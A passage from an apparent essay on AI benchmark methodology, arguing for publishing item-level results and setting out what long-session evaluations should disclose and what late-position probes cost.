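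Releasing results for individual items would let outsiders do more of this analysis. In a position paper, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for benchmark developers to publish each model's response and score for every item. They have started a public collection, OpenEval, with more than 225,000 items from 64 benchmark datasets and over 8 million responses.

In one example of what an average can hide, they analyzed 1,000 short logic puzzles about which animal is afraid of which. The puzzles fell into three groups, largely by correct answer, such as "wolf" or "mouse." Scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name, not only on its ability to reason.

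Item-level data would also help readers check surprising results. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, contain errors. In their comparison of 11 models, removing these questions raises DeepSeek-R1 from ninth place to second and its score from 80.9% to 94.6%. Removal alone can't raise the score that much, because it would have reached only 88.7% even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every removed question. Perhaps the revision also corrected the marking of other answers, which anyone with the individual results could check.

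The main objection to releasing items is contamination, because future models may train on the published questions and answers. Some researchers have proposed encrypting benchmark data or restricting access to it. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy increases the advantage of those who own the data, and that openness helps outsiders detect contamination. Their reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the risk seems to apply to imitations of a test as well as to the original.

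A position analysis can avoid most of this dispute because it doesn't need the text of the questions. It needs only a coded label for each question, a coded label for each session, the position and the score. A developer could publish those four columns and keep the questions private, although outsiders then couldn't check whether the questions were any good.

### The minimum to disclose, and what it costs

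An evaluation that makes a claim about long sessions should disclose at least:

- what the score is meant to measure, and whether that includes keeping up performance over a session
- the positions tested, in both turns and tokens, and any compactions
- what came before the items, and how the evaluator assigned their order
- the success rate on the same items in fresh sessions and at each later position
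- the number of items, sessions and answers at each position, with margins of error that allow for answers sharing a session
- the software around the model, its system prompt and its token limits
- for safety, separate counts of refusal, compliance and technical failure at each position, with the worst position identified
- for any adjusted or weighted score, the formula, the weights, and the result under at least one other reasonable choice

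Most of this information is already in the logs, so publishing it costs almost nothing. The expense comes from running the late probes. The design used for A and B collects 500 answers in fresh sessions, 500 after 20 turns and 500 after 40. If a probe takes 2,000 tokens and each earlier turn adds 2,500, the fresh probes need about 1 million input tokens and the late ones about 77 million. Creating 25 histories of 40 turns adds roughly 50 million, since the program resends the growing conversation at every turn. At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, the fresh probes alone cost about $3, and the full design costs about $385.

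Testing agents costs more because the program resends the history with every call. At ten calls per probe, the total comes to about $2,500, compared with $30 for the fresh probes alone. Output tokens would add to this total, and discounts for repeated input would lower it. Histories from real agent work can cost far more than these simple ones. For example, the estimate for one set of StaminaBench scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.6 is $13,600.

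Evaluators can save money by choosing items adaptively. Truong and colleagues describe a procedure that selects each item to match the current estimate of a model's ability. Across 22 benchmarks and 172 models, it came within 2% of the full benchmark score using 1 to 18% of the items. At 10% of the items per position, testing three positions would take 30% as many answers as one full run. Each item would need its own copy of the session so that the order of selection didn't add another position effect. The savings would be smaller for rare safety failures, which take hundreds of trials at every position to rule out, however well the evaluator chooses the items.
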